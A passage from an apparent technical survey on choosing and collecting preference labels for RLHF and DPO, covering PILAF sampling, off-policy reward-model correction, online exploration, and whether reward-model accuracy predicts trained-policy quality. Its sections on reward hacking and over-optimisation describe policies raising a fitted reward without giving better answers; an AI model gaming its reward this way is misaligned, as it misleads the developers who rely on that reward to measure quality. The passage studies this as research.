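The example also assumes that labels on one prompt never affect another. In a language model, the same weights serve every prompt, so the allocation of labels can change what DPO learns even with unlimited labels. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when no setting of the weights reproduces the true rewards, DPO fits the most frequently labelled pairs best.

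They construct a case with three responses, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with one adjustable parameter. Raising that parameter makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. If most labels compare the first response with the third, DPO raises the parameter, because the first response usually wins. This makes the second response, which is the best, less likely, and the average reward falls below that of the reference policy. More labels in the same proportions would not help.

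None of the four designs accounts for this effect, because all assume that the model can represent the true rewards and that labels only reduce noise. The risk is probably greatest for lopsided allocations such as 279, 7 and 14 labels, which would fit a shared model almost entirely to the near-tie.

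## Choosing how the responses are generated

All the designs so far choose among responses that already exist. If a model gives the best answer to a prompt only 1% of the time, a pool of 16 responses has a 15% chance of containing it. If the pool doesn't contain it, annotators won't see it, whichever pairs the design selects. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that DPO learns faster when good responses appear often in its training data, because they strengthen the gradient.

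Generation can therefore have its own objective. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) uses the KL-regularised objective J to derive a method for generating pairs. The method is meant for the middle of training, when a partly trained policy π exists and the developer is about to buy more labels.

### How a DPO step can lower the policy's value

For a pair of responses, let u be the reward difference that the current policy implies, u⋆ the true difference, and g the gradient of u with respect to the policy's weights. When both responses come from π, the two directions of interest are

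- steepest increase of J: the average of (u⋆ − u) g;
- DPO's training step: the average of (σ(u⋆) − σ(u)) g.

J depends on errors in rewards, while DPO's step depends on errors in preference probabilities. The logistic curve flattens at its ends, so DPO's step is small for an error on a pair whose implied difference is already large. The factor in the step is 0.231 when u is 0 and u⋆ is 1, but 0.029, about an eighth as much, when u is 3 and u⋆ is 4, even though the error in u is the same size.

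This can reverse the direction of a step. In one example, two equally common prompts have two responses each, β = 1, and the policy gives each response a probability of 50%. The implied differences are 0 and 3, and the true ones are 1 and 4. Raising a weight shared by both prompts increases the first implied difference by 1 and reduces the second by 2. Raising the weight lowers J, because 1 − 2 is negative, but DPO raises it because 0.231 − 2 × 0.029 is positive. More labels on pairs from the same policy would only make DPO more likely to step in the wrong direction.

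### How PILAF generates a pair

For small errors, σ(u⋆) − σ(u) is about σ′(u)(u⋆ − u), where σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)). DPO would follow J if each pair turned up 1/σ′(u) times as often as it does under ordinary sampling. That factor has a convenient form:

1/σ′(u) = 2 + exp(u) + exp(−u).

The 2 corresponds to ordinary pairs from π. The exponentials come from two tilted versions of the policy,

π⁺(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) exp(r̂(x, y)) and π⁻(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) exp(−r̂(x, y)),

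where r̂ = β log(π/π₀) is the policy's implied reward. Drawing one response from each produces pairs at a rate proportional to exp(u) or exp(−u), depending on which response comes from π⁺.

The exact scheme also needs a mixing probability and a loss weight for every prompt. Both depend on the normalising constants of π⁺ and π⁻, which are too expensive to compute for a language model. PILAF sets the constants to 1 and proceeds as follows:

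1. For half the prompts, chosen at random, it generates both responses from π.
2. For the rest, it generates one response from π⁺ and one from π⁻, token by token. If h and h₀ are the logits (unnormalised log-probabilities) of the current and reference policies, π⁺ uses (1 + β)h − βh₀ and π⁻ uses (1 − β)h + βh₀.
3. Annotators label the pairs, and DPO updates the policy.

So π⁻ interpolates between the policy π and the reference π₀, and π⁺ extrapolates past the policy, away from the reference. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and the first has probability 88% under π and 50% under π₀. With β = 0.1, its probability is 90% under π⁺ and 86% under π⁻. These small shifts accumulate over a long response.

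In the two-prompt example, the exact scheme correctly makes DPO lower the shared weight. The practical version still raises it, because it has no prompt weights and can correct the balance only among responses to the same prompt. Feng and colleagues justify dropping the constants by saying that exp(r̂) stays near 1 when β is small. But the average of r̂ over the policy's responses is β KL(π ‖ π₀), which reached 2.5 in one of their experiments, and exp(2.5) is about 12.

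### What Feng and colleagues prove

The PILAF paper shows that, under the exact scheme, the gradient of the preference loss equals a negative constant times the gradient of J, plus an error. The error is at most a constant times the average of (u⋆ − u)², so reducing the loss raises J once the implied rewards are roughly right. The constant in this error bound grows like exp(2R) when rewards lie between −R and R, which makes the guarantee weak early in training. If the model can represent the true rewards, DPO with unlimited labels reaches the same optimum under ordinary sampling, so PILAF changes only the optimization path and the statistical noise.

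The statistical argument is that, near the optimal policy, the factor p(1 − p) in each label's information cancels with the frequency at which the exact scheme generates that pair. The information matrix is then proportional to I, the matrix in the trace criterion that shows which errors reduce value. The estimates are therefore most precise in the directions where J is most sensitive, and the optimality gap shrinks in proportion to k/n for k parameters and n labels, whatever the true rewards are.

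The paper's title calls this sampling "optimal", but the sampling doesn't minimise the trace. Information proportional to I leaves the minor directions too uncertain, just as labelling in proportion to importance did in the earlier example with ten features.

### PILAF in training

Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the prompts in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with β = 0.1. The smaller Skywork reward model supplied the labels and also scored the results. They tried labelling a full set of new responses before each round of training, and labelling a new batch at every training step. They also repeated the step-by-step version from a policy that had overfitted to older data. The table gives the final J, where higher is better:

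| How each pair is generated | Full rounds | Every step | Every step, overfitted start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −13.68 | −7.11 | −7.93 |
| Best and worst of 8, by implied reward | −13.37 | −6.77 | −7.28 |
| One from the current policy, one from the reference | −12.80 | −8.96 | −7.82 |
| PILAF | −12.30 | −6.42 | −6.19 |

The figure of −8.96 doesn't match the reward and divergence published beside it, which imply −8.07, but the ranking is the same with either value. PILAF's advantage over ordinary sampling comes partly from staying closer to the reference model. In full rounds, PILAF had a reward of −9.80 at a KL divergence of 25, while ordinary sampling had a reward of −10.16 at a divergence of 35.

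PILAF also reached the other methods' final reward with about 40% less training in the full-round experiment. Feng and colleagues count this as a saving in both labels and computing. However, they label all the pairs in a round before training on them, and their DPO runs last two epochs, so it's unclear how many labels a developer could have avoided buying. A run with 40% fewer labels would show whether PILAF still reaches that reward.

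The full-round comparison starts from the second round because PILAF can't improve the first batch. At the beginning of training, π equals π₀, so every implied reward is zero and PILAF is identical to ordinary sampling.

### When the reward model goes out of date

Methods that train a separate reward model have another problem, because the reward model learns from the starting policy's responses but then scores responses from a policy that keeps changing. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats this as a shift in the data distribution. If the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, the weights that best fit the old responses generally won't best fit the new ones, even with unlimited labels on the old responses.

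They illustrate the problem with a policy that picks points in a square. The true reward is a bumpy surface, the starting policy is a normal distribution around the centre, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units, far too small to fit the whole surface. The reward model ranks points near the centre well, but its ranking accuracy falls as the policy moves outwards, and the true reward rises at first and then declines.

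Their correction, OCRM, refits the reward model on the same labels but gives each pair the importance weight

w = π(y₁ | x) π(y₂ | x) / (π₀(y₁ | x) π₀(y₂ | x)).

If the current policy gives each response in a pair three times as often as the starting policy did, the pair gets nine times the weight. This weighting concentrates the small network's limited capacity on the region where the policy now is. In the square, alternating between policy training and refitting brought the policy close to the optimum in three stages, without new labels.

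The language-model tests use summarisation and chatbot data, with Skywork again as labeller and judge. The scores are win rates against the datasets' reference responses. PPO is the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this step, and GRPO is a variant of it:

| Model and task | PPO or GRPO | DPO | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 43.7% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 64.8% | 75.4% |
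| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 70.3% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 67.6% | 69.5% |

These are large gains, but the importance weights probably explain little of them. Raw weights for whole responses vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues flatten them by raising them to the power 0.001. For one pair to count twice as much as another, its raw weight must then be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as large. OCRM also moves the reference policy at every stage, so the KL penalty keeps the policy near its most recent version instead of the original. In a single-seed test on summaries, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with the moving reference won 67.5%, and full OCRM won 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Over three seeds, the win rates of PPO and OCRM had standard deviations of about two to three points.

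Moving the reference also changes the goal, because J penalizes distance from the original policy. Ackermann and colleagues tested whether PPO with a weaker penalty would do as well as OCRM. Weakening the penalty improved PPO, but it still scored lower than OCRM at the same divergence from the starting policy.

### Reweighting old labels or buying new ones

OCRM needs no further annotation. It requires some extra training of the reward model and the starting policy's probability for every labelled response, so it can't use responses from unknown models. PILAF needs new labels in each round. Generating its responses takes about 1.5 times as much compute as ordinary sampling, because half its pairs require running both the current and the reference model, but generation costs little compared with annotation.

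Old labels quickly become less useful as the policy changes. If the logarithms of the raw weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, then 5,000 reweighted labels give only about as much precision as 90 fresh ones. Flattening the weights avoids this loss of precision but gives up most of the correction. Reweighting also provides no information about how people would judge a kind of response that the starting policy never produced. A developer with a fixed dataset risks little by trying OCRM, but one who can still buy labels will learn more about the current policy by labelling its responses. The two approaches can also be combined by reweighting the labels from earlier rounds in later ones.

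### One batch or several rounds

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* gives a theoretical reason to spread labelling over rounds. Its coverage factor C is larger when the starting policy's responses vary less in the directions that matter for the optimal policy. In the worst case, any method limited to pairs from the starting policy needs on the order of C/ε² labels to bring the error in the policy's weights below ε. On-policy DPO needs about C labels to make its first improvement. The next responses then come from a policy with better coverage, so the number of labels needed for further precision is not multiplied by C.

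If the weights have length at most R, each round needs roughly the larger of C and R²/ε² labels, and the number of rounds grows as log(R/ε). With C = 1,000, R = 4 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, this means four rounds of 1,600 labels, compared with 100,000 labels in a single batch. Under a further assumption about how coverage improves, the middle rounds can be smaller than the first and last.

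Practical constraints favour fewer rounds. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook cited earlier, Lambert explains that vendors schedule annotators weeks or months ahead, so a developer can't postpone a delivery until the next model is ready. A team whose training pipeline isn't working may have to keep buying labels on responses from a model it doesn't trust. Teams also tend to discard more of the early batches because of quality problems, which is a drawback for a theory that recommends a large first round. Still, Meta collected the data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

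A single batch suits a developer who wants to solve for a design once, over a known pool, or who expects the policy to stay near the reference. Several rounds are worth the extra work when the starting policy rarely gives good answers, or when β is small and the policy will move far from the reference.

### Labels saved by online collection

The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts, with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro in place of annotators. They compared four ways of collecting labels:

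- offline, with every response from the starting policy;
- periodic, with the policy retrained from scratch after every 25,600 labels;
- online, with the reward model and policy updated after every 64 labels;
- information-directed, which is online but also chooses the pair.

The information-directed method generates 16 responses to each prompt. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicts which response in each pair would win, and the method selects the pair on which the predictions vary most for labeling. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the performance of offline training with 200,000 labels. Maximizing this disagreement is an accuracy objective, but the responses come from the current policy, so the predictions improve for the kinds of response that the policy now gives.

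The tenfold reduction in labels comes from the full method, which also includes a small change to the policy update that stops performance from collapsing during online training. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, but this assumes that offline training would need a billion labels to catch up, 5,000 times more than they tried. Their online method updates the policy every 64 labels, or more than 300 times within 20,000 labels. A team that receives labels weekly is much closer to the periodic method, which would not yet have made its first update at 20,000 labels.

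Oh and colleagues did little better than random choice in a similar online setting, perhaps because they looked for large implied reward differences instead of disagreement within an ensemble.

### Exploration bonuses

A policy can also stop giving a kind of response after a few unlucky labels, and then nobody labels that kind again. An exploration bonus is a term in the training objective that rewards the policy for responses whose quality is still uncertain. DEPO, the method in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), computes this uncertainty from past comparisons, using the same measure as APO, √(dᵀV⁻¹d).

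They trained Llama-3-8B for three rounds, with equal numbers of rounds for each method and a reward model as labeller. POPO is an earlier method whose bonus doesn't depend on past comparisons:

| Method | Win rate, prompts like those in training | Win rate, general prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, no bonus | 72.5% | 91.2% |
| POPO | 73.2% | 92.4% |
| DEPO | 74.1% | 92.8% |

Zhang and colleagues don't report how many labels DEPO saves. If the rounds were equal in size, interpolating between them implies that DEPO reached online DPO's final win rate with about 10% fewer labels on the first set of prompts and 16% fewer on the second. The source of the responses mattered at least as much. After three rounds, the average reward on general prompts was 0.21 when DEPO drew both responses from the current policy, compared with −2.63 when it paired a response from the previous round's policy with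 one from the reference policy.

The uncertainty term itself probably doesn't produce DEPO's lead over POPO. With the recommended settings, it typically adds 0.02 inside a logistic function, which changes the bonus's gradient by about 2% at most. Where the policy already gives a response more often than the reference policy does, greater uncertainty weakens the push towards that response instead of strengthening it. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) had already proved that earlier bonuses can fail to steer a KL-regularised policy towards uncertain responses, and it derives a condition that a bonus must meet to do so.

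## Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

Researchers who test an accuracy objective usually report ranking accuracy, assuming that a more accurate reward model trains a better policy. Since 2024, several groups have checked this assumption by training policies with many reward models. In most of these tests, accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N sampling better than it predicts the results of training.

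### How the test set changes the score

A reward model's ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which it scores the preferred response higher, can differ greatly between test sets.

Noise in human labels limits a reward model's measured accuracy. If people pick the better response 84% of the time, a reward model that ranks every pair correctly will agree with only 84% of their labels. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. The most accurate reward model agreed with 67% of the votes, and an ensemble of language-model judges agreed with 69%.

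A reward model's accuracy also depends on how many responses it chooses from. Most questions in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) have four responses, one of them correct, so guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% it would score on pairs. A reward model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly would pick the right response out of four only 51% of the time if its errors were independent.

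A third difference is where the responses come from. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from many language models. It correctly ranked 76% of UltraFeedback pairs (its off-policy accuracy), but only 59% of pairs sampled from the policy it was going to train (its on-policy accuracy). Public benchmarks measure off-policy accuracy.

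### Accuracy compared with the resulting policies

In an early test, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model in turn served as the true reward for the other nine. The paper then compared each model's accuracy on RewardBench, an older and widely used benchmark of response pairs, with the share of the possible gain in true reward that the resulting policy achieved. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies.

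This set-up probably makes accuracy look more useful than it is. All ten reward models had the same base model and differed only in how much random noise their labels contained. Real reward models also make systematic mistakes, such as favouring long answers, and a policy can learn to exploit those.

Wen and colleagues also varied which responses the test pairs contained. With best-of-N, accuracy best predicted the policy's performance when the pairs compared a middling response with a poor one. With PPO, it did so when they compared a very good response with a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy further towards high-reward responses. Accuracy measured mostly on easy comparisons with poor responses is therefore a poor predictor of performance after PPO.

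Frick and colleagues used human votes to compare policies trained with nine different reward models. They scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts with each reward model and used the scores to build a DPO dataset for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The top-scored response was labeled as preferred and a response of random rank as rejected. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies and some untrained models. The best policy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, a difference that corresponds to a 56% win rate. The untrained model scored 1178, and four of the nine trained policies did not improve on it.

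Pairwise accuracy on human votes predicted these scores best of the 12 metrics that Frick and colleagues compared, with a correlation of about 0.77. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.95, because there were only nine policies, and the estimate is optimistic because this metric is the best of 12. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results, but all nine reward models did well on RewardBench, so their scores varied little. The experiment also resembles best-of-N more than PPO, because each reward model only chose among responses from the starting policy, and the policy could not exploit the reward model's errors during training.

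Malik and colleagues tested best-of-N and PPO separately. For best-of-N, 113 reward models each chose among 16 responses to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose. For PPO, Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very weak reward models gave worse policies, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all gave similar results, close to the 60.3 of a comparable DPO model. They report the best checkpoint over several training settings, so a policy that peaks and then collapses is scored at its peak, which may hide some differences.

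Some reward models with high benchmark scores did much worse than this in PPO. They came from a different base model than the policy, or their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. The base model had the larger effect. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct did badly with a policy from the Tulu 3 family, even though both descend from the same Llama 3.1 model. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

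Later results are similar. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better policy. A reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to push the policy towards longer answers, while one with 72 billion kept lengths stable. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing a response. The two models' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed while its fitted reward continued to rise.

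RRM-32B often picked the right response for a bad reason, such as preferring a sympathetic answer because it used bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of its correct choices had reasons that did not match the reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Across all their reward models, Lai and colleagues found that accuracy correlated with policy quality at only 0.22 to 0.38. When they counted a choice as correct only if the reasons also matched the reference, the correlations rose above 0.9.

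Plain accuracy predicts policy quality poorly in that study in large part because of the single collapse. Across the other six reward models, the correlation between accuracy on the HelpSteer3 benchmark and policy quality is about 0.8 (calculated from the published scores). Accuracy may therefore be a fair guide to policy quality until a policy starts to exploit an error in the reward model.

Several of these correlations are hard to interpret because the samples are small. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe their benchmark as a faithful predictor of policy quality and report rank correlations of 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. They used six reward models, and a rank correlation across so few must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

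### Reward models that barely separate the policy's responses

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every pair correctly always picks the best available response, however small the differences between its scores. Training a policy also depends on the size of those differences.

To see why, suppose that each response to a prompt has its own adjustable logit. Policy gradient methods, which include PPO, change the logit of response y at a rate of

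π(y) (r̂(y) − V̂),

where r̂ is the fitted reward and V̂ its average over the policy's responses. The true reward, whose average is V, therefore starts to change at a rate equal to the sum over responses of

π(y)² (r̂(y) − V̂)(r(y) − V).

The KL penalty doesn't affect this initial rate, because its gradient is zero when the policy equals the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the rate is at most the standard deviation of the fitted rewards times the standard deviation of the true rewards, both taken over the policy's responses. If a reward model gives all those responses nearly the same score, the true reward can hardly change, even if the model ranks them perfectly.

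This calculation covers only the first instant, and the gradient could in principle grow quickly afterwards. Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't. For any policy that generates text token by token, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average variance of r̂ over the policy's responses)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance to a thousandth of its value makes this lower bound ten times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the fitted one.

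Razin and colleagues also prove that accuracy can't make up for low variance. In the simpler setting with one logit per response, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to improve the policy, while another that gets nearly every pair wrong improves it quickly by scoring one good response far above all the others. Both are extreme constructions, and they stress that high accuracy does no harm in itself.

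Multiplying every reward by the same small number is the simplest way to reduce the variance, but some training software, such as the common optimiser Adam, largely undoes this by adjusting its steps to the size of the gradient. Adam can't undo the effect on the KL-regularised objective, where dividing all fitted rewards by ten gives the same optimal policy as multiplying β by ten. In the South African example, with β = 0.5 and a reward difference of 1, the optimal share of the better answer was 83%. If the reward model ranks the answers correctly but gives a difference of only 0.1, training to the optimum raises the share from 40% to only 45%.

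Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback pairs and pairs sampled from the policy, with the reward model ArmoRM as simulated ground truth. They made a sixth by compressing the true rewards while keeping their order, and put all the reward models on a common scale:

| Reward model | Variance over the policy's responses | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
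|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| UltraFeedback pairs only | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one learned reward model even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. This advantage was temporary, because the true reward levels off sooner under a learned reward model and may then fall. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. The correlation was highest,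 at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy.

The negative figure for on-policy accuracy depends on the artificial sixth model. The five ordinary reward models rank in the same order by on-policy accuracy and by variance, so the experiment can't show which of the two matters more among realistic reward models. It does show that off-policy accuracy can be misleading, because the model with the highest off-policy accuracy of the five had the lowest on-policy accuracy and the lowest variance.

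High reward variance alone doesn't ensure a better policy either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest gain in fitted reward, but not a matching gain in true reward. The best reward model also differed between policies, as the theory predicts, because the same reward model can give widely spread rewards to one policy's responses and nearly equal rewards to another's. Malik and colleagues did not measure variance, but this may partly explain why reward models from a different base model did badly in their PPO experiments.

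### Errors that do no harm, and some that help

Ranking accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, although their effects on training differ. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses the same logit formula to sort reward errors into three kinds.

The familiar harmful error is a high score for a bad response. It can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its fitted reward without giving better answers. Unless the response is in fact the best one, a wrong score is benign if the score is below the policy's average fitted reward, because training makes the response less likely either way. A wrong score is also benign if the policy almost never gives the response.

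Beneficial errors are more surprising. In a simulation, Shang and colleagues give an excellent response a true reward of 1, a mediocre response 0.8, and bad responses −1. Suppose a prompt has one excellent response, one mediocre response and many bad ones, and the policy starts by giving the excellent response 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20%, and spreads the remaining 79% thinly over the bad ones. Its average reward is −0.62.

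If the reward model is perfect, the logit of the mediocre response rises at a rate of 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, and that of the excellent one at 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016. The mediocre response's logit rises about 18 times as fast because the policy gives that response much more often. Since probabilities must sum to one, the excellent response's probability at first falls by about 4% per unit of training time. The policy then concentrates on the mediocre response and improves very slowly, because the responses it gives now differ little in reward. Even if all the bad responses have disappeared and the excellent one still has a probability of 0.1%, that probability grows by only 0.04% of its current value per unit of time.

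If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of −1, the excellent response is the only one that scores above average, and its probability grows by about 2% per unit of time from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that training with the correct rewards can take longer than this by any amount of time, provided the excellent response is rare enough at the start.

Their theorem assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and no KL penalty. The last assumption matters because, with a penalty, the optimal policy itself may favour the mediocre response. With β = 0.5 in this example, the optimal policy gives the mediocre response 85% of the time and the excellent one 6%. The policy that is optimal for the erroneous rewards gives a bad response more than half the time, and its optimality gap is 0.63, compared with 0.70 for the untrained policy. The optimal policy favours the excellent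 response over the mediocre one only when β is below about 0.07. The same error can therefore speed up training for a developer who wants the highest reward, but remove most of the benefit of training for one who wants to stay close to the reference.

Shang and colleagues found a similar effect in a real language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two formatting requirements, one of which was much easier to meet at first. When each requirement earned half the reward, the policy could learn the easy one and neglect the other. Rewarding only answers that met both requirements could teach the policy both. In some other cases, partial rewards worked better.

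### An accuracy measure that allows for harmless errors

Shang and colleagues turn the first kind of benign error into a new metric. Let V̄ be the average score that the reward model gives to a sample of the policy's responses to a prompt. Harm-aware accuracy is the share of test prompts for which

the highest score of any dispreferred response < max{r̂(x, y_w), V̄}.

Ordinary accuracy checks only whether the dispreferred response scores below r̂(x, y_w), the score of the preferred response. Suppose the preferred response scores −0.5, the dispreferred one −0.2 and the policy's average response 0. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training would make both responses less likely. If the policy's average were −0.3, both metrics would count a mistake. Harm-aware accuracy therefore depends on the policy, and a developer would have to recompute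 it for each one.

Harm-aware accuracy can overrate a reward model. If the preferred response in this example is the best one available, the low score stops the policy from learning it, yet the metric still counts the reward model as correct. Preference labels alone don't show whether the preferred response is excellent or merely better than the other one.

To test the metric, Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, repeating every run three times. They used RLOO, a policy gradient method that needs less computation than PPO, and again took ArmoRM's scores as the true rewards. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model by harm-aware accuracy usually lost less true reward than choosing it by ordinary accuracy. But every correlation was below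 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, even a correlation of 0.4 isn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

They also tried weighting each test example by how likely the policy was to produce its responses. This did not help consistently, which is surprising because errors on unlikely responses should matter less. The weights use the average probability per token, to avoid penalising long responses. This makes them much more even than the probabilities of whole responses, so the test may have been weak.

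### Over-optimisation

The theory of flat objectives mainly concerns early training. Later, a policy may start to exploit the reward model's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a 6-billion-parameter reward model as simulated ground truth. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised policies against them. The true reward rose to a peak and then fell, while the fitted reward kept rising.

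With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true reward closely followed

- d(a − b d) for best-of-N;
- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The peaks are at d = a/(2b) and d = exp(a/b − 1), so a smaller b lets the policy move further before the true reward declines. For reinforcement learning, a was almost the same for reward models of every size, and larger ones had a smaller b. Since log d is zero at d = 1, the formula gives them all almost the same gain at that point, and larger reward models give a higher gain only when the policy moves further. This may help explain why Malik and colleagues' PPO results levelled off, if their policies stayed fairly close to the initial policy.

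More labels also raised the true reward and reduced over-optimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that threshold, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but going through the same comparisons four times did not. Gao and colleagues trained the whole network, so the threshold may not apply to designs that fit a linear reward on frozen features.

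A KL penalty did not solve the problem in their experiments. For a given divergence from the starting policy, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty acted much like early stopping. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. DPO and related methods have the same problem, even though they have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that their win rates follow the same curve as reinforcement learning.

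The simplest cause of over-optimisation is noise, which also caused the regret in Zhu and colleagues' problem with four responses. If the fitted reward is the true reward plus independent noise and both parts follow normal distributions, the fraction of any gain in fitted reward that is real equals

variance of the true reward / (variance of the true reward + variance of the noise).

Wen and colleagues link this fraction to ranking accuracy and compute the relationship numerically. It also has a simple form, from the standard formula for the chance that two correlated normal variables have the same sign:

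real fraction = sin²(π(accuracy − ½)), where π is the number 3.14….

If a reward model's errors were only random noise, 21% of a gain in fitted reward would be real at 65% accuracy, half at 75%, and about 90% at 90%. But Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall with more optimisation, and Wen and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy could have very different curves. Random noise alone would explain neither result, so some errors must be worse than random noise.

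### Low average error with a bad policy

A single rare response is enough to separate accuracy from policy quality. Suppose the reference policy gives a bad response with probability q. The true reward is −1 for that response and 0 for all others. The reward model is exactly right about the others, but gives the bad one a score of β log(1/q). The policy that is optimal for the fitted rewards multiplies the bad response's weight by

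exp(β log(1/q)/β) = 1/q,

which exactly cancels its rarity. The bad response then has the same weight as all the others together, and the policy gives it about half the time.

With q equal to one in a million and β = 0.1, the wrong score is 1.38. The average error over responses from the reference policy is about 0.0000024, and only about two in a million random pairs contain the bad response. The reward model would look perfect on a test of any realistic size, but the optimality gap is about 1.1. As q shrinks, the average error approaches zero while the policy still gives the bad response half the time. No guarantee on average error or ranking accuracy under the reference policy can therefore ensure a small gap for every reward model.

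A larger β gives some protection. With β = 1, the same score of 1.38 would multiply the response's weight by only 4, to four in a million. Rarity also helps during training, because a policy gradient method can't reinforce a response it never samples. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently rare responses barely affect the policy for a limited training time. However, the required rarity grows exponentially with that time. In one simple case, a probability of about two in a million is low enough for one unit of training time, but two units require about one in ten billion. Rarity gives best-of-N similarly limited protection, because a very rare response seldom appears among 16 samples but would often appear among a million.

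### What this means for choosing labels

Best-of-N results shouldn't count as evidence about a trained policy. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule and Shen and colleagues' D-optimal rules both picked better responses from a fixed sample. Given Malik and colleagues' results, this is a good reason to use the rules for best-of-N, but for PPO it mainly shows that the reward models aren't very poor.

Test pairs should come from the policy that the reward model will train, although Wen and colleagues found some evidence against this. For PPO, accuracy on the policy's own responses predicted the result slightly better than accuracy on the original benchmark did (a correlation of 0.65 compared with 0.61), but for best-of-N it was a worse predictor (0.64 compared with 0.75). However, their reward models had all learned from the same pairs with different amounts of noise, so a model that was worse on one set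 of responses was probably worse on the others too. Razin and colleagues' reward models learned from different sources, as reward models do in practice, and those with higher on-policy accuracy mostly had lower off-policy accuracy.

In the same experiment, reducing the share of on-policy pairs from 100% to 75% lowered on-policy accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points and raised off-policy accuracy by 10. Spending part of a label budget on other models' responses could therefore help the reward model stay accurate when the policy drifts during training. The best share will depend on how far the policy moves, and Razin and colleagues did not set out to optimise it.

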